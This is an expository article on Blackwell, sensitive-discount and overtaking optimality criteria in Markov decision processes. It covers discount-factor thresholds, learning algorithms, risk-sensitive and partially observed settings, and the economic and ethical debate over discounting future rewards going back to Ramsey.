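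Ties cause a further difficulty. If the payments are 4, −12 and 9, the deal is worth (2 − 3γ)², so accepting is optimal for every γ. But at γ = 2/3 refusing is equally good, and an algorithm that solves the problem at this γ may return it. Refusing isn't Blackwell optimal, because the deal has a positive value for every larger γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) therefore defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as a threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It proves that this threshold, which is 2/3 in the example, exists in every finite MDP.

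### From gain to bias to higher orders

For γ close to 1, we can write the value of a stationary policy in a finite MDP as a series in powers of 1−γ:

V = g/(1−γ) + b + c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + …

The series exists because V is a ratio of polynomials and bounded rewards keep it from growing faster than 1/(1−γ). The coefficients g and b are the gain and the bias. For the bonus, the series stops after two terms, since 5 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) + 4. Hordijk credits a version of this expansion to Miller and Veinott.

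As γ approaches 1, each term becomes negligible compared with the one before it. We therefore compare two policies by their gains, then by their biases if the gains are equal, then by c₁ if the biases are also equal, and so on. The table gives pairs of reward streams that first differ at successively higher orders.

| Better stream for γ near 1 | Worse stream | Difference in value | Deciding order |
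|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 forever | 5, then 1 forever | γ/(1−γ) − 5 | −1 (gain) |
| 5, then 1 forever | 0, then 1 forever | 5 | 0 (bias) |
| 1, 0, then 0 forever | 0, 1, then 0 forever | 1−γ | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, then 0 forever | 0, 2, 0, then 0 forever | (1−γ)² | 2 |
| 1, 0, 3, 0, then 0 forever | 0, 3, 0, 1, then 0 forever | (1−γ)³ | 3 |

In the third row, the totals are equal, so the stream with the earlier reward is better. In the fourth, the average arrival times are equal too, and the stream with more spread-out rewards is better.

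Arthur Veinott turned these comparisons into a series of optimality criteria in 1969. A policy π* is *d-sensitive optimal* if, for every policy π and every starting state,

lim inf (1−γ)^(−d) (V_γ(π*) − V_γ(π)) ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

For d = −1, d-discount optimality is average optimality. For d = 0, it is bias optimality, which selects the policies with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. Each criterion implies those with smaller d, and a policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it meets all of them.

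Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe how to calculate the higher orders one at a time. The next order is the bias we would get if the reward in each state were minus the previous order's value. For the stream 1, 0, 0, …, the bias is 1 at the start and 0 afterwards, so order 1 is −1. For 0, 1, 0, …, the bias is 1 at the first two steps, so order 1 is −2. The first stream is therefore better. (These numbers are the coefficients of a series in (1−γ)/γ, which ranks policies in the same way as the series in 1−γ.)

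According to *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), a policy in an MDP with n states is Blackwell optimal if it is discount optimal of order n−2. A lower order may not be enough. Consider a choice between refusing a deal and accepting it for successive payments of 1, −2 and 1, which takes four states, one for each payment and one for the end. Accepting is worth (1−γ)² more than refusing, so orders below 2 do not separate the two. Longer deals that use the coefficients of (1−γ)^d as payments require order d and take d+2 states.

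However, these deals need very large payments, the largest being 184,756 for d = 20. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic and rewards are integers of size at most W, a much lower order, at most proportional to √(n(1 + log W)), is enough. Their method gives no such improvement when transitions are random.

### How close to one is close enough

If the bonus in the opening example is R instead of 5, the threshold is R/(R+1), which approaches 1 as R grows. So any general bound on the threshold must depend on the size of the rewards. It must also depend on the transition probabilities, because a rare event can have the same effect as a small reward.

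Allamigeon and colleagues therefore use three parameters: the number of states n, the largest absolute reward W, and a common denominator M for all transition probabilities. Rewards have to be integers. Every discount-optimal policy is then Blackwell optimal if

γ/(1−γ) > 4 W M^(n−1) C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The opening example has n = 3, W = 5 and M = 1. The bound is then 120, so any γ above 120/121 ≈ 0.992 is enough. The true threshold for γ/(1−γ) is 5.

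At the threshold, a policy that is Blackwell optimal ties with one that isn't. Allamigeon and colleagues show that we can detect the tie by comparing policies that differ in only one state. With ρ = (1−γ)/γ, each comparison becomes a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients and degree at most n−1. Earlier work compared arbitrary pairs of policies, which gave polynomials with about twice the degree and much larger coefficients.

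A bound due to Cauchy then keeps the roots away from zero. Suppose no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, and divide out any powers of ρ so that the constant term isn't zero. The constant term is an integer, so its size is at least 1. If ρ is positive and below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than

H(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = Hρ/(1−ρ) < 1,

so they can't cancel the constant term. The polynomial has no positive root below 1/(2H), and inserting the bound on H for these comparisons gives the theorem.

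Thresholds can really be this extreme in their dependence on M. In a maximising version of the authors' hard example, the agent can stay at the bottom of a ladder for nothing or pay 2W−1 to try to climb it. Each of the n−1 moves to the top succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure on the way sends the agent back to the bottom. The top pays 1 per step forever. Climbing is Blackwell optimal, but a discounting agent tries only if γ/(1−γ) exceeds a threshold of at least

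(2W−1) M^(n−1).

With W = 1 and M = 2, the threshold is about 1,033 for 11 states and over a million for 21 states. The general bounds for these cases are about 3.8 million and 3 trillion, so they are far from exact, although they contain the same factor M^(n−1) as the thresholds. It is an open question whether the remaining binomial factor is needed.

An agent that doesn't climb has an average reward of 0 instead of 1, so even average optimality needs an extremely high γ here. Deterministic problems need a less extreme γ for average optimality, because the bound on γ/(1−γ) grows only as W n³. With n = 20 and W = 10, this bound is 53,200, compared with 239,400 for bias optimality and about 14 million for Blackwell optimality.

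For deterministic problems with a fixed W, another theorem shows that the logarithm of the Blackwell threshold grows at most in proportion to √n log n. In the hardest known examples, it grows in proportion to (n log n)^(1/3). These examples are longer, repeated deals like the one that pays 3, −10 and 8. The threshold is the largest root below 1 of the polynomial whose coefficients are the payments. Narrowing the gap between these growth rates is therefore closely tied to the number theory question of how close to 1 a root of a polynomial with small integer coefficients can be.

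The size of the threshold matters because many algorithms take time proportional to 1/(1−γ) or worse. For a single agent, linear programming avoids this problem because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, which grows only polynomially under these bounds.

### Learning from experience

An agent that estimates rewards from noisy samples can't reliably find the Blackwell optimal policy by solving its estimated MDP. Boone and Tuynman give an example in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, with θ unknown. The first policy also has an advantage at the beginning, which makes it the only bias-optimal policy if θ is 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. When θ is 0, its estimate will keep falling on both sides of 0, so an agent that trusts the estimate will keep choosing the wrong policy about half the time.

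The remedy is to treat small differences as ties. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm tries actions at random and estimates the MDP. After t steps, it treats actions that differ by less than about t^(−1/4) at one order as equal and compares them at the next. This tolerance shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation errors, which shrink roughly as t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps, for example, the tolerance is 0.1 and typical errors are around 0.01. The algorithm therefore eventually classifies both true ties and true differences correctly. For every order, including Blackwell optimality, the probability that it recommends a wrong policy goes to zero.

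Knowing when to stop is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm of this kind can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee, with any chosen confidence, that its recommendation is optimal if and only if the MDP has a unique *Bellman optimal* policy. In their setting, a policy is Bellman optimal if its own gain and bias solve the average-reward form of Bellman's equation.

The condition is the same for every order, so certifying that a policy has the best average is possible in exactly the same problems as certifying that it is Blackwell optimal. Average optimality is much less demanding, but it can still be impossible to certify. Suppose a machine has two buttons that both give an average reward of 0.5. Either button is an optimal choice, but no finite amount of data can rule out that the other gives slightly more, so the agent's recommendation can never be certified.

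The general proof uses the same idea. If there are several Bellman optimal policies, arbitrarily small changes to the MDP can make each of at least two of them the only average-optimal policy. If there is only one, it remains the only Bellman optimal policy after any sufficiently small change, so the agent can stop once its data rule out all larger changes.

These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, an agent that tries actions at random may fall into a trap before learning to avoid it. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies rather than optimal ones, which avoids the need to detect exact ties.

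### Risk aversion and shorter reasoning

Blackwell's proof also relies on a stationary policy being optimal for each discount factor, which can fail for an agent that cares about risk. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study agents that maximise

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)],

where S is the discounted total reward and a negative θ means risk aversion. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, so the agent becomes less cautious about them. For example, suppose it can repeatedly choose between an even chance of 8 at the next step and a safer option, which pays 1 now and has a 10% chance of 8 at the next step. With θ = −1 and γ close to 1, the risky option is at first worth about 0.7 and the safer one about 1.1. Once the discount has reduced the stakes to a tenth, they are worth about 3.2 and 1.6 in the rewards of that time. The agent should therefore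 switch to the risky option at some point.

*Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) uses a similar example to show that a non-stationary policy can beat every stationary one. A weaker form of Blackwell's theorem holds under Pitera and Stettner's assumption that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. For each step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discount-optimal policy uses at step n maximises the long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent follows it forever. How close γ has to be may depend on n.

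Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply Blackwell thresholds to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, discounted by the length of its reasoning. If length is capped and there are finitely many policies, every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

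γ may have to be very close to 1 for this to hold. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens (the units in which the model writes), and another is right 89% of the time and uses 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ exceeds about 0.999986. In experiments on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues substantially shortened the models' answers while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

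### Infinite and hidden states

The delay problem has no Blackwell optimal policy, because the best number of waits grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Stopping after three waits is optimal only for γ between 0.9375 and 0.96. The state is the number of waits so far, so there are infinitely many states and stationary policies, and the policies' values keep crossing as γ approaches 1.

Finitely many states aren't enough if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x immediately. It then earns 1 per step forever with probability 1 − x², and nothing otherwise. The value is

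x + (1 − x²) γ/(1−γ),

which is highest at x = (1−γ)/(2γ). Each positive x is therefore optimal for at most one γ, and x = 0 is never optimal.

Both examples still have a policy that is nearly optimal for every γ close to 1. A policy is *Blackwell ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best value for every γ close enough to 1. In the delay problem, stopping after 199 waits is within 0.01 of the best for every γ above 0.99998. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) uses the same idea for *robust* MDPs, where the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities. It notes that the criterion is useful only for small ε, since every policy satisfies it once ε is as large as the largest reward.

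Hidden states create the same difficulty as the delay problem, even when there are finitely many. Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other gives nothing. At each step, the agent can listen, which gives a hint that is right 80% of the time, or open a door, which is final. However sure the agent is, it could still be wrong, and enough further hints would make it more likely to choose correctly. If γ is close enough to 1, listening for longer is worth the delay. So no policy that ever opens a door is Blackwell optimal, and neither is listening forever.

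The agent can still do well with a fixed rule. If it waits until one door has four more hints than the other and then opens that door, it chooses correctly with probability 256/257, after fewer than seven hints on average. Its normalised value is within 0.01 of the optimal value for every γ above 0.9995.

In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that when there are finitely many states, actions and observations, for every ε > 0 some policy is ε-optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. This holds even though the agent may have infinitely many possible beliefs about the hidden state.

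Their result doesn't extend to all problems with infinitely many states, even if the agent can see the state. In Ross's counterexample, the agent can switch once from a steady income to a higher but temporary one. The best normalised value approaches 9/16 as γ approaches 1, but the value of any fixed policy approaches at most 1/2, because any given switching time is too early once γ is close enough to 1. So no policy is Blackwell ε-optimal for ε below 1/16.

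Optimality criteria that agree in finite MDPs can also disagree when the state space is infinite. Veinott proposed comparing policies by their expected total rewards up to each horizon, averaged over longer and longer horizons. Denardo, Miller and Lippman showed that, with finitely many states and actions, this is equivalent to maximising discounted value as γ approaches 1. Flynn shows in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* that the equivalence can fail when the state space is countably infinite.

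## Overtaking optimality and streams that cannot be ranked

Veinott's comparison of total rewards up to each horizon belongs to an approach that began in economics. We can compare two policies' running totals of undiscounted reward to see which is ahead in the long run, instead of giving each policy a value. A reward then counts the same whenever it arrives, but some pairs of policies can't be ranked.

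### Ramsey's objection to discounting

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling the practice "ethically indefensible".

Without a discount, total enjoyment over an infinite future can be infinite under many plans. Ramsey therefore assumed that the rate of enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss.

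In the best plan, the rate of saving times the marginal utility of consumption (the benefit of spending one more pound) equals the current shortfall, which is Bliss minus current utility. Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. Spending £200 gives a utility of 3, and Bliss is 8. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, spending one more pound delays its progress towards Bliss by 1/300 of a year. The delay reduces total utility by 5/300 = 1/60 of a unit, which is also the benefit of the extra pound at that level of spending. The family should therefore save £300 of its £500. Ramsey conceded that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

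He also worked out a discounted version but insisted on a constant rate. If people applied a higher rate to the fifty years ahead of them than to later years, people in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would use the higher one. Strotz developed this point into his theory of inconsistent planning 27 years later.

Ramsey's method requires some plan to have a finite total shortfall. In the 1960s, the growth economists Atsumi, von Weizsäcker and Gale removed this requirement by comparing plans directly with each other.

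### Comparing running totals

Let S_T(π) be the expected total reward over the first T steps under policy π. A policy π* is *overtaking optimal* if, for every policy π,

lim inf [S_T(π*) − S_T(π)] ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

In other words, for every ε > 0 there is a step after which π* is never more than ε behind π.

One policy overtakes another if it passes this test against the other but not vice versa. A weaker version of optimality requires only that no other policy overtakes π*. Studies of economic growth have often used this version, according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017).

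Veinott's criterion, *average overtaking*, averages the leads. Writing D_t for S_t(π*) − S_t(π), it requires

lim inf (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_T)/T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

An overtaking optimal policy is also average-overtaking optimal, because if the leads are eventually all above −ε, the lower limit of their average is at least −ε.

### A choice between two cycles

The following deterministic MDP has three states and no overtaking optimal policy. The agent makes a single choice in the starting state, then alternates between a state that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives a reward of 2. It can either take a reward of 1 and enter the cycle at the 0-reward state, or take no reward and enter at the 2-reward state.

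| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second stream | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total of the first | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total of the second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lead of the first | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The lower limit of the lead is −1 whichever stream we subtract from the other, so neither choice passes the test. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the resulting policy is behind the first stream at every odd step and behind the second at every even step. Under the weaker version, both choices are optimal because neither overtakes the other.

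The average of the leads is 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on, which converges to zero, so average overtaking gives a tie. With a geometric discount, the difference in value is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1−γ)/(1+γ).

The difference is positive for every γ between 0 and 1, so only the first choice is Blackwell optimal. It tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the choices have equal bias.

The last two criteria differ because they weight the leads differently. For any two policies, the discounted difference is

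(1−γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …).

This is a weighted average of the leads in which earlier leads count slightly more. Here the first stream takes the lead first, so it is strictly preferred under discounting. Blackwell optimality therefore retains slight impatience even in the limit, whereas the timing of a single reward makes no difference under overtaking or average overtaking.

The table shows the best choice if we change the first reward in the first stream.

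| First reward | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Blackwell | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Second | Second | Tie |
| 1 | None | Tie | First | Tie |
| 1.5 | None | First | First | Tie |
| 3 | First | First | First | Tie |

Jonsson uses nearly the same example to argue that average reward is not selective enough and overtaking is too selective. He then asks whether average overtaking could be improved on by another criterion under which raising a reward improves a stream, swapping two rewards leaves it equally good, and three further consistency requirements hold. He proves that if a stationary policy in a finite MDP is best among stationary policies under at least one such criterion, it is also best among them under average overtaking.

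The proof compares a stream with a delayed copy of itself. Adding 1 to the first reward of each stream in the example gives 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The second stream is the first delayed by one step, with a reward of 1 added at the start. Since 1 is the first stream's average reward, Jonsson's *compensation principle* implies that the two are equally good.

### When an overtaking optimal policy exists

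Running totals depend on how well placed the agent is when we stop counting. Suppose the average-reward Bellman equation has a solution, with best average J and bias v(s). If a policy always picks actions that attain the maximum in the equation, then

S_T = TJ + v(s_1) − E v(s_{T+1}).

Such a policy is ahead just after it collects rewards, when its prospects are poor. In the two-cycle example, the state that pays 2 is worth 1 more than the state that pays 0. At any moment, one choice has the agent in the better state and the other in the worse, so the lead keeps alternating.

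This problem can also arise without a fixed cycle. Suppose an agent without debt can borrow 1, for a reward of 1. At each step while it is in debt, there is a probability of 1/2 that it must repay, which gives a reward of −1 and lets it borrow again. If it starts without debt, its expected total reward after T steps is p_T, the probability that it is then in debt.

If the agent always borrows when it can, p_T converges to 2/3. It could instead stay out of debt for a long time and then borrow, which brings p_T close to 1, but only briefly. Whatever the agent does,

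p_{T+1} ≤ 1 − p_T/2,

so p_T is at most 2/3 at least once in every two steps. For any policy, a rival can arrange to have just borrowed at infinitely many of those steps and be about 1/3 ahead each time. So no policy is overtaking optimal. But the inequality also keeps the long-run average of p_T at or below 2/3, so always borrowing is average-overtaking optimal.

Brown found a finite example without cycles in 1965. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, note that one policy in Brown's example still beats all other stationary policies, as the policy of always borrowing does here. They give an example in which no stationary policy beats all the others, although the process converges exponentially fast.

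Average overtaking avoids these failures. Veinott introduced it in 1966 and conjectured that finite MDPs always have a stationary policy that is optimal in this sense. Denardo and Miller proved the conjecture in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968).

In 1979, Denardo and Rothblum returned to ordinary overtaking optimality in finite MDPs. A simple sufficient condition for an overtaking optimal policy is that only one action in each state attains the maximum in Bellman's equation, and that always taking it leads to the same long-run distribution over states from every start. A policy that keeps deviating from these actions with substantial probability loses a fixed amount each time and falls behind without limit. If its expected number of deviations is finite, its distribution over states converges to the same one, so its final position gives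 it no advantage to offset the losses from deviating. The borrowing problem fails this condition because borrowing and staying out of debt both attain the maximum.

With infinitely many states, the equation may have no solution, and v may be unbounded. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* therefore assumes that a solution exists. Hernández-Lerma and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *Infinite-horizon Markov control processes with undiscounted cost criteria*, use uniform ergodicity, under which the effect of the starting state fades at a rate that doesn't depend on that state. They also use Lyapunov conditions, which keep the process from drifting away forever.

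The delay problem has infinitely many states and no overtaking optimal policy, even in the weaker sense. Stopping after n+1 waits gives 1/((n+2)(n+3)) more reward than stopping after n waits, and this difference is permanent. Each longer wait therefore overtakes the shorter one, and every stopping time overtakes never stopping. Unlike in the two-cycle example, the criterion ranks all the stopping times, but none of them is best.

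Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, found similar behaviour in a finite MDP. They count a policy as beaten if some other policy has a strictly higher total at every late step, even if the lead shrinks to zero. In one of their examples, the agent can essentially take the loan above only once. The probability that it is still in debt halves at each step, so borrowing one step later doubles the expected total at every late step. Never borrowing is worse than borrowing at any step, so every policy is beaten. All these policies are still overtaking optimal under the definition with the lower limit, because the differences between their totals go to zero.

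For deterministic finite MDPs, Flesch and colleagues prove that an unbeaten policy always exists if the agent can't randomise. One such policy follows a path to a loop with the highest possible average reward, then repeats the loop forever. The path must give the largest total reward of any path to such a loop. Every Blackwell optimal policy in these problems is also unbeaten.

### No score treats every time alike

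A better rule than overtaking might rank more pairs of streams. Economists have studied two requirements for such a rule:

- **Equal treatment of times.** Swapping the rewards at two steps leaves the stream equally good. Economists call this anonymity.
- **Sensitivity to every reward.** Raising the reward at some step, without lowering any other, makes the stream better. This is the strong Pareto principle.

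Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of infinite streams can meet both requirements if it is also continuous, meaning that sufficiently small changes to the rewards can't reverse a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that even without continuity, no rule that scores each stream with a real number can meet both. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) notes that this holds even if rewards can take only two values.

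To see why, let q_1, q_2, q_3, ... be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let stream A_x have reward 1 at step n if q_n is below x, and reward 0 otherwise. Let B_x be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1. By sensitivity, B_x has a higher score than A_x, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

For any y larger than x, infinitely many fractions lie between x and y, so A_y has ones at infinitely many steps where A_x has zeros. If A_y has a 0 where B_x has its extra 1, we can swap that 1 with a 0 in B_x at one of these steps without changing the score of B_x. A_y then has a 1 wherever the resulting stream does, and infinitely many more, so A_y has a higher score than B_x. The gap for y therefore lies entirely above the gap for x. Since each gap contains a fraction, there must be a different fraction for every real number x. This is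 a contradiction, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many fractions.

The theorem does not apply to a discounted sum, because swapping two rewards changes the sum. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) describes the obstacle as "one of representation rather than of ranking". For instance, the overtaking criterion meets both requirements but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove that no score can preserve the overtaking ranking.

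The theorem causes no problem in a single finite MDP, where we only need to compare finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Average overtaking ranks these policies by gain and then by bias, and we can number them in that order.

Another option is to weaken sensitivity by requiring a stream's score to rise only when every one of its rewards rises. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) reports that the smallest reward in the stream is a suitable score when rewards are whole numbers from 0 up. No suitable score exists if rewards can be any number between 0 and 1.

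In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show that a score exists if and only if the possible rewards contain no subset ordered like the positive and negative integers, which continue without end in both directions. They also prove that this condition stays the same under a slightly more demanding form of sensitivity. The payments in the delay problem, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, meet the condition because they have no infinite descending sequence.

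Such scores can be poor objectives. The smallest reward is 0 for both the stream 0, 1, 1, 1, … and a stream of zeros. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the lower limit of the average reward is somewhat more sensitive. It rises whenever no reward falls and the share of the first T steps with improved rewards goes to one as T grows. But improving only finitely many rewards still doesn't change it.

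### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can meet both requirements if we give up the score. His proof extends a partial ranking to all pairs of streams using the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices to be made at once without a rule for making them. The proof therefore doesn't show how to order any particular pair that the partial ranking leaves unranked.

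Jonsson cites a 2010 result by Luc Lauwers that no explicit definition can give a complete ranking that meets both requirements. Even for streams of zeros and ones, such a ranking would yield a *non-Ramsey set*, which divides the infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that non-Ramsey sets exist, but they can't define one explicitly.

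Any explicit rule that meets both requirements must therefore leave some streams unranked. Average overtaking ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies generate in finite MDPs, but a history-based environment can produce more irregular streams. For example, average overtaking can't rank a steady reward of 0.5 against alternating runs of ones and zeros that double in length, because the difference between their total rewards swings ever more widely in both directions, and so does the average of that difference.

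We could also rank bounded streams with a generalised average called a *diffuse charge*, which assigns weights to sets of steps and gives every finite set weight zero. This gives every stream a score but fails the sensitivity requirement. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) show that it doesn't guarantee an optimal policy either, by constructing a charge and a finite MDP in which no policy attains the best score. Earlier work implies that this can't happen if the charge also satisfies the time value of money principle.

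### Discounting or incompleteness

Defenders of discounting can use the impossibility theorems to argue that some requirement must be dropped, and that treating times unequally is acceptable in order to get a single value that ranks every stream. They can also point to the heavy saving that Ramsey's rule requires of early generations.

Critics can accept the theorems and give up assigning each stream a single score. An agent only needs to compare the streams its policies can produce, and in finite MDPs average overtaking can compare these without favouring early rewards. This reply is weaker for general environments, where the agent may have to choose between streams that average overtaking cannot rank.

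Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes two other defences of discounting in public policy. One is that a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences, and citizens discount the future in their private decisions. The other is that public investments should earn at least as much as private ones. Robinson notes that the two defences lead to the same discount rate only under special conditions.

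Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting enjoyment, so the argument from investment returns doesn't answer his objection. A pound today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a pound next year, but this doesn't make next year's enjoyment less valuable. The argument from citizens' preferences concerns enjoyment, but future generations have no say in those preferences.

Ramsey had been less strict in a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, where he had said that he discounted the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. On this reading, a person may care less about her own later enjoyment, but a society shouldn't give less weight to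 the enjoyment of later people. The ethical objection to discounting then depends on whether the rewards in a stream go to one person or to different people.
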